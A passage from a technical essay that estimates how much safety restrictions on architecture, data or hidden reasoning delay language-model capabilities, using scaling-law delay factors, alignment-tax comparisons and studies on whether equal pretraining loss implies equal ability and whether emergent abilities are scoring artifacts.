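| Constant, 0.02 nats | 1.12 | 1.35 | 3.5 | 17.6 |
| Proportional, 2% | 1.12 | 1.12 | 1.12 | 1.12 |
| Fixed waste, 12% | 1.12 | 1.12 | 1.12 | 1.12 |
| Lower exponent | 1.12 | 1.28 | 1.54 | 1.70 |

"12% more compute" and "0.02 nats" describe the same experiment, but extrapolations from them differ by a factor of three at r = 0.10 and a factor of sixteen at r = 0.05.

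To tell the forms apart, the team has to measure the gap at several scales. With about 50 times as much compute, the reducible loss halves to 0.5. A constant gap would still be 0.02 nats, while a proportional one would have shrunk to 0.01. The team therefore needs to measure differences in loss to within a few thousandths of a nat, on runs spanning nearly two orders of magnitude in compute. This is feasible only with careful tuning. Distinguishing a constant penalty from a slightly lower exponent is even harder.

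Some penalties may not appear in small runs at all. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained models with combinations of training recipes and public datasets from 2019 to 2025, using up to 10^19 FLOP. They compared the models by their scores on ten fairly easy benchmarks, because loss on one dataset isn't a fair way to compare models trained on different data. Six years of better recipes, including changes in architecture and optimizer, reduced the compute needed by a factor of only 3.7, while better data reduced it by a factor of 12.

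Going by these figures, restricting architectures could increase the compute needed by at most a modest factor. But Patel and Han argue that much of the value of architecture research comes from keeping training stable and affordable as models grow, which small experiments don't measure. They also suspect that careful data selection matters less for large models because they have capacity to spare. If they are right about both, small runs underestimate the effect of restricting architectures and overestimate the effect of restricting data.

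### Less ability at equal compute, more compute for equal ability

We can measure a restriction's effect on ability by how much worse the restricted model scores on the same compute budget, or by the delay factor, which is how much more compute it needs to get the same score. For abilities that appear abruptly, the two measures can give very different impressions of the effect.

Imagine two tests whose scores depend only on loss. On the abrupt test, the score jumps from 0 to 80% when loss reaches 1.917. On the gradual test, the score rises by 1 percentage point for every 0.01 nats and stands at 40% at the same loss. The unrestricted developer reaches a loss of 1.917 with 7·10^24 FLOP, and a developer with a constant penalty of 0.02 nats reaches it with 2.5·10^25. Suppose that both have 10^25 FLOP to spend:

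- On the abrupt test, the unrestricted model scores 80% and the restricted one 0.
- On the gradual test, the unrestricted model scores about 41% and the restricted one about 39%.

On both tests, the restricted developer needs 3.5 times as much compute to match the score that the unrestricted developer got at 7·10^24 FLOP, even though the gap between their scores is 80 points on one test and 2 on the other.

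This holds for any score f(L) that depends only on the loss L and improves as L falls. Restricted and unrestricted models must reach the same loss to get a given score, and the delay factor is the ratio of the compute that the two developers need to reach that loss. The function f affects this ratio only by determining which loss a score corresponds to, so a steep f and a shallow f give the same delay at the same loss.

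The long delays in the first table therefore come from the slow fall of loss with compute and the assumption of a constant penalty, not from emergence. Progress on general-knowledge questions, where the models of Du and colleagues improved from the start, would be delayed as much as progress on exam questions at the same loss. When an ability improves gradually, the delay grows with each higher score. On the gradual test above, the restricted developer needs 3.5 times the compute to reach 40% and 17.6 times to reach 45%.

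When an ability emerges abruptly, the measured effect of a restriction depends on how much compute the developer uses. Before either model reaches the threshold, both fail the test, and a team might conclude that the restriction does no harm. Between the two onsets, only the unrestricted model has the ability. Once both models have passed the threshold, the difference disappears or becomes small. A developer who trains in the middle range has a strong reason to drop the restriction, even though catching up takes no more compute than it would for a gradual ability, where the developer would barely notice the difference.

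The equal delays depend on the assumption that loss alone determines the score. Training after pretraining can already raise the score without lowering the pretraining loss. OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning model o3 had about the same pretraining loss, but their capability scores were 127 and 149. Lorica (2026), who reports these scores in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, credits reinforcement learning with much of the gain.

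### A tax on training and a tax on use

Safety researchers often call what developers give up to make a system safer an alignment tax. Leike (2022), in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, proposes measuring the lost performance in compute. The delay factor is also measured in compute, but Leike counts the compute used to run the model. If the safer model needs T% more inference compute to recover the performance it lost on some capability, the tax is T%. For example, if the safer model matches the original only when it answers every question twice and submits the better answer, the tax is 100%.

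A delay factor of 3.5 is a 250% tax in the same sense, but on training compute. A training tax applies once per model, while an inference tax applies to every query. Under the refitted Chinchilla law, a developer who optimally uses 3.5 times as much training compute gets a model about 1.9 times as large. Inference compute per token rises roughly in proportion to model size, so the larger training run also leads to an inference tax of about 90%.

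If an ability appears abruptly, extra inference compute may not make up for a small loss penalty. Repeated attempts help a model that sometimes succeeds, if there is a way to identify the successes. A model that is guessing on a four-option exam gains nothing from a second attempt, because its answers carry no information about which option is right. The developer can then recover the ability only through training.

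Leike thinks even a 10% performance tax could be prohibitive in a competitive market, because customers can switch easily to a cheaper or better model. To see how strict that standard would be for training, we can solve the delay formula for the penalty:

δ = r·(1 − F^(−γ))

where F is the largest delay factor the developer will accept. An F of 1.1 allows a penalty of only 1.7% of the reducible loss, or 0.0017 nats at r = 0.10. An F of 2 allows 0.012. Training is only part of a developer's costs, so a 10% training tax would raise prices by less than 10%.

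Leike also argues that a much larger tax, tenfold or even a hundredfold, could be acceptable for AI systems that do alignment research, since they don't have to compete for customers. If the research would otherwise cost 1% as much as developing the next model, a 1,000% tax raises that to only 11%. But this assumes that the taxed system can do the work, and a system below the onset of an ability the research requires can't.

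### From compute to calendar time

A delay in compute becomes shorter in practice as compute gets cheaper and methods improve. Effective compute combines both: it is physical compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, the factor by which better methods reduce the compute needed for a given result. If effective compute grows g-fold each year, it grows by the delay factor F in

delay in years = ln F / ln g

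Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has recently grown more slowly, by a factor of 2.5 a year, so fivefold growth may not last.

Estimates of algorithmic progress vary more. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates a gain of about sixfold a year. *Algorithmic progress in language models*, an earlier study by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, found that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every 8 months between 2012 and 2023, which is a gain of 2.8-fold a year. The 90% confidence interval for the halving time is about 2 to 22 months. The small-scale gains that Patel and Han measured multiply to about 44-fold over six years, or 1.9-fold a year.

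Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish attributes much of the recent progress to better algorithms. His evidence is that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, were trained with less than 10^26 FLOP (reported in Chinese by IT之家, *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs*, 2026). The last row of the table therefore leaves out growth in training compute.

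| Yearly growth in compute | Yearly growth in efficiency | Combined | Delay factor 1.35 | Delay factor 3.5 | Delay factor 17.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5× | 6× | 30× | 1.1 months | 4.4 months | 10 months |
| 5× | 2.8× | 14× | 1.4 months | 5.7 months | 13 months |
| 2.5× | 2.8× | 7× | 1.9 months | 7.7 months | 18 months |
| None | 6× | 6× | 2.0 months | 8.4 months | 19 months |

Because waiting time grows with the logarithm of the extra compute needed, a 17.6-fold delay takes only 2.3 times as long to overcome as a 3.5-fold delay, though it requires five times as much compute. Even so, four to eight months is a long time for a company whose rivals accept no restriction. To get the ability on the original date, the company has to spend 3.5 times as much on the training run, which is about how much frontier training costs rise in a year, according to Epoch AI's figures.

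The conversion assumes that restricted and unrestricted developers improve at the same rate. But a restriction on architecture or training methods may rule out some future improvements. Suppose efficiency grows sixfold a year without the restriction and fivefold with it, while compute grows fivefold for everyone. The restricted developer then falls behind by 0.7 months each year, on top of the initial delay.

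Developers' own loss curves allow a more direct estimate of the delay, which is the penalty divided by the yearly fall in loss and needs neither E nor γ. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's pretraining losses since GPT-3.5 in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to these losses in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. A penalty of 0.02 nats would have delayed OpenAI by 11 months at the earlier rate, but would delay it by only 1.5 months at the later one.

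These figures can't be combined with the Chinchilla constants because OpenAI measured loss on its own codebase, and code is easier to predict than ordinary text. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) reports a loss of about 0.91 for GPT-4, which is only half the irreducible loss in the Chinchilla refit. A restriction that adds 0.02 nats on web text might add more or less on code. OpenAI also didn't plot its losses against training compute, so outsiders can't use them to estimate γ. Raschka (2026) regrets this omission in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*.

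The recent rate may not be a good guide either. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that the held-out dataset is small and that the figures may not correct for a change of tokenizer after GPT-4. In the forum post *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) offers the simpler explanation that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and then two years of research and delayed scaling took effect at once. If so, the fast rate is partly a one-time catch-up, and the same penalty would mean a delay of more than 1.5 months once the catch-up ends.

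## Whether two models with equal loss have equal abilities

The argument's second premise is that a restriction raises a model's loss without moving the threshold η, so a restricted model that eventually reaches η would gain the ability just as an unrestricted model does. Du and colleagues showed that the threshold is the same for models of different sizes, whose scores fell on one curve when plotted against loss. But a safety restriction would change the architecture, the training method or the data, and models that differ in these ways may have different abilities at the same loss.

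### Predicting one loss from another

Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, provide the main evidence for the premise. They took over 6,000 checkpoints and compared each one's loss on ordinary text with its test loss, the average loss on the correct answer when the model sees only the question. For models with the same training setup, the two losses followed a curve:

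L_test = E_test + k·(L_text − E_text)^κ

E_test and E_text are the lowest losses that models trained on that data could reach on the test and on the text, and k and κ are fitted constants. The team then changed one part of the setup at a time and checked whether the new models stayed on the old curve.

- **No visible effect:** model size, the length of the training sequences, the learning rate and its schedule, and weight decay (a setting that keeps parameters small).
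- **Small effect:** the tokenizer and the architecture. The architectures included Mamba, which carries a compressed state from token to token instead of looking back at all earlier tokens as a transformer does.
- **Large effect:** the training data. Two Llama models with 417 million parameters, one trained on educational web pages and the other on C4, had the same average loss of 3.58 over five collections of text. Their average losses on five tests were 4.04 and 4.78.

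Lourie and colleagues call this pattern the perplexity-capability correspondence. Under this correspondence, models trained on the same data to the same perplexity have the same capabilities. They assume it in their study, which lets them compare designs by pretraining loss alone.

Mayilvahanan and colleagues measured the loss on correct answers, not how often models chose them. Their Mamba models never beat chance on ARC-Challenge, a set of hard science questions, yet the loss-to-loss curve fitted their loss on it as well as on the other tests. We can therefore infer little about when an ability appears from a smooth relation between two losses. The nine tests covered commonsense and exam knowledge, but none was dedicated to math or programming.

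The correspondence between pretraining loss and test loss is also loose compared with the penalties at issue. A Mamba and a Llama model trained on the educational pages both reached a pretraining loss of 2.90 on held-out pages, but their average test losses were 3.88 and 4.04. Slightly smaller models of both kinds had a pretraining loss of 2.98 and test losses about 0.3 higher. Test loss therefore fell about four times as fast as pretraining loss, so the 0.16 gap between the architectures corresponds to about 0.04 nats of pretraining loss. The same calculation for two other training sets gives about 0.02 nats or less. These are single runs, so part of each gap may be noise. Still, an architectural effect that is "small" by this standard could move a threshold by 0.04 nats, twice the penalty in the earlier examples.

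### Prompted models that reason better than their loss suggests

Several later studies did test math and found that models with equal loss can differ in ability. These studies prompted their models, meaning the models answered test questions without further training, often after seeing a few solved examples.

A looped transformer passes its activations through the same layers several times, which gives it the depth of a larger network with fewer parameters. In *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts*, Saunshi, Dikkala and colleagues (2025) compared looped models with an ordinary transformer that has 24 layers and 1 billion parameters. All the models in the table trained on the same 250 billion tokens and used about the same compute per token. The last column covers simple puzzles, such as following a chain of variable assignments.

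| Model | Perplexity | Loss compared with the first row (nats) | Facts from memory | Questions on a given passage | Math word problems | Simple puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 layers | 7.40 | – | 11.2 | 33.9 | 29.3 | 47.5 |
| 12 layers, looped twice | 7.90 | +0.065 | 9.3 | 30.8 | 34.3 | 51.2 |
| 6 layers, looped 4 times | 8.42 | +0.129 | 8.2 | 28.7 | 29.8 | 56.1 |
| 4 layers, looped 6 times | 8.79 | +0.172 | 6.7 | 26.2 | 24.8 | 56.9 |
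| 24 layers, trained to resemble a looped model | 7.38 | −0.003 | 12.5 | 36.2 | 36.4 | 57.2 |

The 12-layer looped model had a higher loss than the ordinary one and recalled fewer facts, but it solved more math problems. For the model in the last row, the training objective also rewarded similar weights in successive blocks of layers. This raised the math score by 7 points but left the loss almost unchanged.

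Saunshi and colleagues also plotted scores against loss during training. Looped and ordinary models followed nearly the same line on factual questions. On math problems and questions about a passage, the looped models scored higher at equal loss. The size of this advantage depends on how the layers are looped. A model that looped only its middle layers had a lower perplexity than the plain 12-layer loop (7.81) but scored just 28.3 on math.

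Mixture-of-experts models split each feed-forward layer into parallel sub-networks, called experts, and send each token through only a few of them, so a developer can add parameters without adding compute per token. For *Optimal Sparsity of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models for Reasoning Tasks*, Nakamura, Ishikawa and colleagues (2025) trained models with 8 to 256 experts per layer, of which 2 to 16 were active for each token. They trained each model on 125 billion tokens, about a quarter of them from math texts.

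Nakamura and colleagues found that adding experts steadily lowered the pretraining loss, and scores on TriviaQA and HellaSwag improved with it. On GSM8K and a harder variant, scores improved at first and then got worse while the loss kept falling. At equal loss, models with more active experts did better at math. Scores on two programming tests followed a similar pattern. Some of the training data came from GSM8K, but the pattern in the prompted models remained when the researchers removed it.

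This is a more serious problem for the premise than a shifted threshold, because no function that only rises as loss falls can describe a score that goes up and then down. One likely cause is that the models with the most experts had too little data for their size. Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge that a larger corpus might favor more experts even for reasoning. They also report that the learning rate and the initialization can separate math scores from loss in the same way. This suggests that Mayilvahanan and colleagues saw little effect of optimizer settings on the relation between loss and scores partly because of the tests they chose.

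*Parameters vs FLOPs* (2025) describes a milder version of the effect. In its mixture-of-experts models, scores on world knowledge, commonsense and language understanding tracked pretraining loss regardless of what share of the experts was active. Models with a smaller active share did worse at equal loss only in reading comprehension. The paper suggests that these models had too little computation per token to work through the passage.

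*Post-LayerNorm Is Back* (Chen and Wei, 2026) reports a similar mismatch in very deep networks. Two standard transformers with 3 billion parameters each were trained on the same 250 billion tokens, one with 256 layers and the other with 64 layers of twice the width. The wide model had a clearly lower training loss, but the wide and deep models averaged almost the same over 14 benchmarks (52.2 and 52.3). The deep model scored higher on GSM8K (38.1 to 35.3), while the wide one scored higher on several commonsense tests.

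Chen and Wei also compared two placements of the normalization layers, which rescale a network's activations. The standard design normalizes the input to each layer. Their own design, Keel, also normalizes the sum of each layer's input and output, after multiplying the input by a large constant to keep training stable. At the lowest learning rate they tried, the standard model had a slightly lower training loss but averaged 49.5 against Keel's 50.5. This result casts doubt on Lourie and colleagues' use of the correspondence between loss and ability to decide where normalization layers should go.

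However, the Keel evidence is the weakest of the four. Chen and Wei report the losses only as curves, which show training loss rather than held-out loss. GSM8K has 1,319 questions, so the deep model's 2.8-point lead is only about 1.5 standard errors.

### Equal loss before fine-tuning

If two models assign the same probabilities to every possible text, they respond to every prompt in the same way, even if they differ internally. Fine-tuning can still make them respond differently, because it changes the parameters that produce those probabilities. The objection that equal loss doesn't guarantee equal ability arose mainly from models that researchers had trained further.

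Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*, cite earlier cases in which different architectures had the same loss but performed differently, and show that this can also happen within one architecture. They generated text from artificial grammars, so they could calculate the lowest possible loss exactly, and trained models to fill in missing tokens. They then froze each model and trained a linear classifier on its activations to identify a grammatical feature of the sentence.

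An ordinary model with 235 million parameters reached a loss of 3.204, and a classifier trained on its activations was right 89.9% of the time. A second model had an extra training objective meant to spoil its activations without affecting the loss. It reached a loss of 3.206, but its classifier was right only 83.1% of the time. A hypothetical model whose activations were the correct probabilities would have the lowest possible loss, 3.196, but a classifier trained on those probabilities was right only 71.2% of the time.

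Liu and colleagues attribute such differences to flatness, or how little the loss changes when the parameters change slightly. Because text is partly unpredictable, training updates remain noisy even at the lowest possible loss. Liu and colleagues prove that under certain conditions this noise moves the parameters toward flatter regions. In their experiments, flatter models also did better on the later task. The effect was clearest near the lowest possible loss, which models of real text don't reach.

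Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, found a related effect in more realistic models. Plasticity is how well a model learns from further training. The usual setting for weight decay is 0.1. For a model with 1 billion parameters and 140 training tokens per parameter, this setting gave the lowest loss:

| Weight decay | Pretraining loss | Penalty (nats) |
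|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.6088 | – |
| 0.3 | 2.6208 | 0.012 |
| 1.0 | 2.7064 | 0.098 |

After fine-tuning on six reasoning datasets, the two models with higher loss did noticeably better than the one with the lowest loss, and the model trained with a weight decay of 0.3 did best. With 20 tokens per parameter, models of up to 1 billion parameters had the lowest loss at a weight decay of 0.5 to 0.6, but performed best after fine-tuning at 1.0. For a model with 4 billion parameters, a weight decay of 1.0 gave both the lowest loss and the best fine-tuned performance.

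Lower loss still tended to go with better fine-tuned performance in these experiments, though weight decay produced exceptions. Han and colleagues add that the benefit of lower loss may outweigh that of plasticity in very large models or very long training runs. Their results don't contradict those of Mayilvahanan and colleagues, who tried weight decay only at 0.033 and 0.1 and did no fine-tuning.

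Developers fine-tune nearly every model they release, so a restriction's effect on plasticity matters in practice. But Du and colleagues reported thresholds for prompted models, so the results on plasticity aren't evidence that those thresholds move. Some differences between prompted models survive further training. Nakamura and colleagues trained their models on math problems with reinforcement learning, and separately took each model's most frequent answer out of 128. Both methods raised GSM8K scores, but models with too many experts still did worse despite their lower loss.

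### The delay when the threshold moves

The delay formula can include a threshold that moves. Suppose a restriction adds a constant penalty δ and also moves the threshold from η to η′. The restricted developer must then bring K·C^(−γ) down to η′ − E − δ instead of η − E − δ, which gives

delay factor = ((η′ − E − δ)/(η − E))^(−1/γ)

If η′ = η, this reduces to the earlier formula. If the threshold rises by exactly δ, there is no delay. If it rises by more than δ, the factor is below 1 and the restricted model gains the ability with less compute, despite its higher loss. The table uses the refitted Chinchilla exponent, a penalty of 0.02 nats and a reducible loss of 0.10 at the original threshold.

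| Movement of the threshold (nats) | Delay factor |
|---|---|
| Falls by 0.02 | 17.6 |
| Falls by 0.01 | 7.4 |
| None | 3.5 |
| Rises by 0.01 | 1.8 |
| Rises by 0.02 | 1.0 |
| Rises by 0.03 | 0.59 |

Shifting the threshold changes the delay as much as changing the penalty by the same amount, but loss curves show only the penalty. A developer who measures the penalty δ to within 0.001 nats but doesn't know whether the threshold moved by 0.01 nats can't tell a delay factor of 2 from one of 7.

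One design choice, such as looping, can advance one ability and delay another. The 12-layer looped model can be viewed as the 24-layer model with the restriction that layers share weights. This restriction raises loss by 0.065 nats at equal compute, yet the looped model passed the ordinary model's math score of 29.3. Looped models must therefore reach that score at a loss more than 0.065 nats higher than ordinary models do. On factual questions, looped and ordinary models with the same loss scored nearly the same, so the threshold hardly moved and the loss penalty would delay the ability by the full amount.

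### Where in the text the loss rises

Thresholds can move because a restriction may raise the loss evenly or only on a few tokens, and the average loss can be the same in both cases. Suppose a model solves a problem only if it gets five particular tokens right in a row, and it gives each a probability of 0.9. It succeeds 59% of the time. Raising the loss by 0.01 nats on every token lowers this to 56%. If tokens like these five make up 1% of the text, raising the loss by 1 nat on them alone increases the average by the same 0.01 nats, but it cuts each probability to 0.33 and the success rate to 0.4%.

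To work out how concentration affects the delay, we assume that an ability appears when the loss on the tokens it depends on (the relevant tokens) falls to a fixed level.

1. In unrestricted models near the threshold, each fall of 1 nat in average loss comes with a fall of s nats on the relevant tokens.
2. The restriction raises the loss on the relevant tokens by d.
3. To cancel this rise, extra training must lower the average loss by d/s.

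The ratio d/s therefore replaces δ in the original delay formula. The next table applies the new formula to an average penalty of 0.01 nats, again with a reducible loss of 0.10 at the threshold. It uses s = 4 as an illustration, which is the rate at which test loss fell in the Llama and Mamba comparison.

| Where the penalty falls | Rise on relevant tokens, d (nats) | d/s | Delay factor |
|---|---|---|---|
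| Only on irrelevant tokens | 0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Evenly on all tokens | 0.01 | 0.0025 | 1.15 |
| In proportion to how fast training improves each token | 0.04 | 0.01 | 1.8 |
| Only on the relevant tokens, 10% of the text | 0.10 | 0.025 | 5.0 |
| Only on the relevant tokens, 1% of the text | 1.00 | 0.25 | The ability never appears |

Only the middle row agrees with the simple formula. In that case, the restriction undoes a little of the training on every kind of text, so the restricted model resembles an unrestricted one trained with less compute. The loss threshold would stay the same only if the models were alike in this way.

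The average loss can hide nearly all of the damage from a restriction. If the restriction adds 1 nat on 1% of tokens and an unrelated change lowers the loss by 0.01 nats on the rest, the measured penalty is almost zero. Developers can guard against this by measuring loss separately on the kinds of text that matter to them, such as worked solutions to math problems.

Extra loss concentrated on certain tokens may also explain the looped models' results. These models have fewer parameters in which to store facts, so their extra loss is probably mostly on tokens that require recall, with little on the steps of a calculation. Breaking the loss down by token would test this explanation, but Saunshi and colleagues did not do so.

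### When the premise is safe and when it is weak

The premise that equal loss means equal abilities is safest for restrictions that only use up compute, such as a rule that a fifth of every training budget must go to safety computations. Such a rule leaves the developer with an ordinary model that had less training, and the experiments of Du and colleagues and of Snell and colleagues covered such differences in size and training length. The premise is also fairly safe for abilities that depend mainly on stored knowledge, even if the restriction changes the architecture, because factual recall tracked loss in both looped and mixture-of-experts models.

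The premise that equal loss means equal abilities is much weaker when a restriction changes the training data. Mayilvahanan and colleagues found that training data had by far the largest effect on their curves, and a filter that removes one subject is designed to concentrate the loss penalty on that subject. The premise is also weak for changes to the training objective or the optimizer if the developer will fine-tune the model before judging it. It fails if a restriction prevents the formation of a circuit that the ability needs, because the ability would then not return however far the loss fell.

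A limit on hidden reasoning is one of the weak cases, because it restricts depth, and depth helps with multi-step problems more than its effect on loss suggests. If looping improves math at equal loss, a cap that forbids looping should make math worse at equal loss. The model would then have to reach a lower loss before the ability emerged, so the delay would be longer than the loss penalty implies.

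Chain-of-thought reasoning may recover some of the difference. *Parameters vs FLOPs* reports that it helped mixture-of-experts models more than it helped ordinary models with a similar number of active parameters. A developer who accepts a cap on hidden depth should therefore measure the delay with chain of thought switched on, since the cap leaves it available.

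## Whether the threshold comes from the scoring rule

The argument's first premise is that a model gains a new ability once its loss falls below a threshold. A rival explanation is that the threshold comes from how the test is scored. If a test gives no credit until an answer is completely right, a model can improve for a long time before its score rises.

### How steady improvement can look abrupt

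Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, put this explanation into a formula. Suppose that a model's average loss on the tokens of correct answers, ℓ, falls smoothly with scale. The model then gives each correct token a probability of about e^(−ℓ), which rises smoothly. An exact-match test passes an answer only if all n of its tokens are right. If errors are independent, the pass rate is

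exact match = (e^(−ℓ))^n = e^(−nℓ)

The table applies this formula to answers of 10 and 100 tokens. The last column approximates token edit distance, a gentler score that counts the tokens someone would have to add, delete or replace to correct the answer.

| Loss per answer token (nats) | Probability of each correct token | Exact match, 10 tokens | Exact match, 100 tokens | Wrong tokens per 100 |
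|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 90.5% | 37% | 0.005% | 9.5 |
| 0.05 | 95.1% | 61% | 0.7% | 4.9 |
| 0.03 | 97.0% | 74% | 5.0% | 3.0 |
| 0.02 | 98.0% | 82% | 13.5% | 2.0 |
| 0.01 | 99.0% | 90% | 37% | 1.0 |
| 0.005 | 99.5% | 95% | 61% | 0.5 |

The number of wrong tokens halves from the first row to the second, but a model could easily score zero both times on a test of 100 long questions. Further down the table, small reductions in loss produce large gains in exact matches.

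A small loss penalty lowers the pass rate much more on long answers than on short ones. Raising the loss from 0.02 to 0.03 nats per token cuts the pass rate on 100-token answers from 13.5% to 5.0%, a drop of almost two-thirds. The same increase cuts the pass rate on one-token answers by 1%.

This example assumes the full penalty falls on the answer tokens. Ordinary text has a loss of about 2 nats per token, so a rise of 0.01 in pretraining loss is a rise of 0.5%. If the restriction instead raised the loss on every token by 0.5%, the loss on the answer tokens would go from 0.02 to 0.0201 nats, and the pass rate would fall only from 13.5% to 13.4%.

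Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that errors are not independent, but the formula doesn't need that assumption. When a model samples its answer, the probability that it writes a particular text is exactly e raised to minus the total loss on that text. Differences in loss between questions matter more. If the loss per token is 0 on half the questions and 0.04 on the other half, the average is 0.02, but the model passes 51% of the questions. The formula also fails for a model that always writes its most probable token, because such a model makes no mistakes on an answer whose tokens each have a probability above one half.

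On this account, the onset of an ability depends partly on the size of the test. With q questions, we expect the first success when q·e^(−nℓ) reaches 1, which happens at a loss of

ℓ = ln q / n

For 100-token answers, the threshold is 0.046 nats on a test with 100 questions and 0.092 nats on a test with 10,000. A threshold that moves when questions are added comes from the measurement, so adding questions is a simple way to check a claimed threshold, provided that random guesses almost never succeed.

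### Tests on arithmetic, BIG-bench and images

Schaeffer and colleagues tested their explanation on four GPT-3 models with 350 million to 175 billion parameters. The models multiplied two-digit numbers and added four-digit numbers after seeing two solved examples. When the answers had four or five digits, exact-match accuracy stayed low and then rose sharply with model size. Token edit distance, calculated from the same outputs, improved steadily.

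With more test questions, every model, even the smallest, scored above chance on exact match, and accuracy fell roughly geometrically with answer length, as the formula predicts. This is the paper's best evidence because it shows improvement where accuracy had seemed flat, even under the strict scoring rule.

The edit-distance result is weaker. The two largest models differ in size by a factor of 26, so the four data points can't rule out a sudden change between those two. Edit distance also gives credit for partial skills. A model can get the first digit of a four-digit product by estimating the product's size, and the last digit by multiplying the factors' last digits. Its answer is then at most two replacements from the correct one, even if it can't do the full multiplication.

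For a broader test, Schaeffer and colleagues looked at which scoring rules were used where emergence had been claimed on BIG-bench. In a hand-annotated list of these claims, only 4 of the benchmark's 39 preferred rules appeared, and two of them accounted for over 92% of the claims. These two were exact match and multiple-choice grade, which gives 1 if the right option has the highest probability and 0 otherwise. The strength of this evidence depends on how common the two rules are, because if most BIG-bench tasks used one of them, most claims would involve them whatever the cause.

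They also warn that a few sharp jumps could appear by luck, since BIG-bench has at least 220 tasks, which with about 40 scoring rules and 10 model families makes some 88,000 combinations.

Finally, the team produced "emergent" abilities on purpose in image models, where nobody had reported any:

- **Reconstructing photographs:** The error of small networks fell smoothly as the networks grew. When the team instead counted the images whose error was below a fixed cutoff, the score jumped.
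- **Recognizing handwritten characters:** Transformers improved gradually on single characters. When a model had to classify a whole sequence correctly to get any credit, the improvement looked abrupt.
- **Recognizing handwritten digits:** Convolutional networks, a standard design for images, showed the same contrast between single digits and sets of digits.

These experiments show that a scoring rule can create a threshold, but not that it created any particular threshold in a language model. Schaeffer and colleagues say that language models may still have emergent abilities and that only some earlier claims appear to be mirages.

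Tianshi Li, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, told Quanta Magazine (2024) that the paper doesn't explain how to predict which scores will jump, or when. Wei's *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities* likewise lists the difficulty of prediction first among the reasons emergence is notable. The formula partly answers this objection for exact match, since anyone who can extrapolate the loss on answer tokens can calculate the pass rate, but multiple-choice scores are harder to predict.

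### Multiple-choice tests and the right baseline

The formula for long answers can't explain the flat stretch on MMLU, where the answer is one of four options. What remains of the explanation is that the test counts each question as simply right or wrong. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theory text, writes this as

A = P(Z > τ)

where Z is a continuous score that improves with scale and τ is the level at which an answer counts as right. *From Approximation to Emergence* shows that A can rise steeply while Z changes gradually.

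Even with a step on each question, accuracy rises sharply only if many questions cross τ at about the same loss. On a two-option test, let Z be the log-probability of the right option minus that of the wrong one, so that τ is 0. Suppose the average of Z rises from 0 to 0.5 nats. If Z varies between questions with a standard deviation of 1 nat, accuracy rises from 50% to only 69%. If the standard deviation is 0.1 nats, accuracy rises to nearly 100%.

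Du and colleagues tested whether the threshold comes from the scoring rule by rescoring their checkpoints on MMLU and C-Eval with two continuous measures, the probability of the correct option and the Brier score. For each question, the Brier score adds up the squared differences between the model's probabilities and the correct values, which are 1 for the right option and 0 for the others, so lower scores are better. Under both measures, the models did better than chance only once their loss fell below a threshold, as they had when scored by accuracy.

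The Brier score did fall before the threshold, which might look like the gradual progress that Schaeffer and colleagues predicted. Du and colleagues reply that the fall showed no knowledge of the answers. On MMLU and C-Eval, each letter is correct equally often. For a model that ignores the question and always gives the same four probabilities, the expected score is

Brier = 0.5 + (the sum of the four squared probabilities)

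| Fixed probabilities for A, B, C and D | Expected Brier score | Expected accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1.50 | 25% |
| 0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 | 0.80 | 25% |
| 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 0.75 | 25% |

On four-option questions, a model can halve its Brier score, from 1.5 to 0.75, just by spreading its probability evenly across the options. Because 0.75 is the chance level, a fall towards it is not evidence of knowledge. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) describes this argument as shifting the debate from whether a measure is continuous to how its values compare with a suitable baseline.

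A Brier score above 0.75 doesn't prove ignorance, though. A model that puts all its probability on one option and is right half the time scores 1.0, which is worse than if it had spread its probability evenly. In Du and colleagues' data, accuracy and the probability of the correct option were also at chance above the loss threshold, and these two results justify their reading.

Du and colleagues also reinterpret a figure from Schaeffer and colleagues in which Google's LaMDA models improve smoothly on four BIG-bench tasks under the Brier score. They suspect that the plotted scores had been divided by the number of options. The chance levels would then be 0.25 for two options, 0.1875 for four and 0.16 for five, and only the largest model would have beaten them. If so, the smaller models were only learning to guess more evenly. But Du and colleagues are guessing how the figure was prepared,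 and a single model above chance can't show whether the improvement was abrupt.

The reply by Du and colleagues is also incomplete, because they tested continuous measures on only two of the four thresholds they reported. The other two are on GSM8K and its Chinese translation, where the model writes a solution of many tokens and is scored by exact match. The explanation by Schaeffer and colleagues is most plausible for these two, and the correlation between GSM8K scores and loss already suggested slow progress before the supposed onset.

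### Why the wrong options matter

Another continuous measure is the perplexity of the correct answer. In *Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales*, Xia, Artetxe and colleagues (2022) followed six models from Meta's OPT family, with 125 million to 175 billion parameters, on 74 multiple-choice tasks from BIG-bench. Larger models assigned lower perplexity to the correct options, but also to the incorrect ones. Even strings of random tokens became easier to predict, probably because larger models are better at recognizing what kind of text they have been given.

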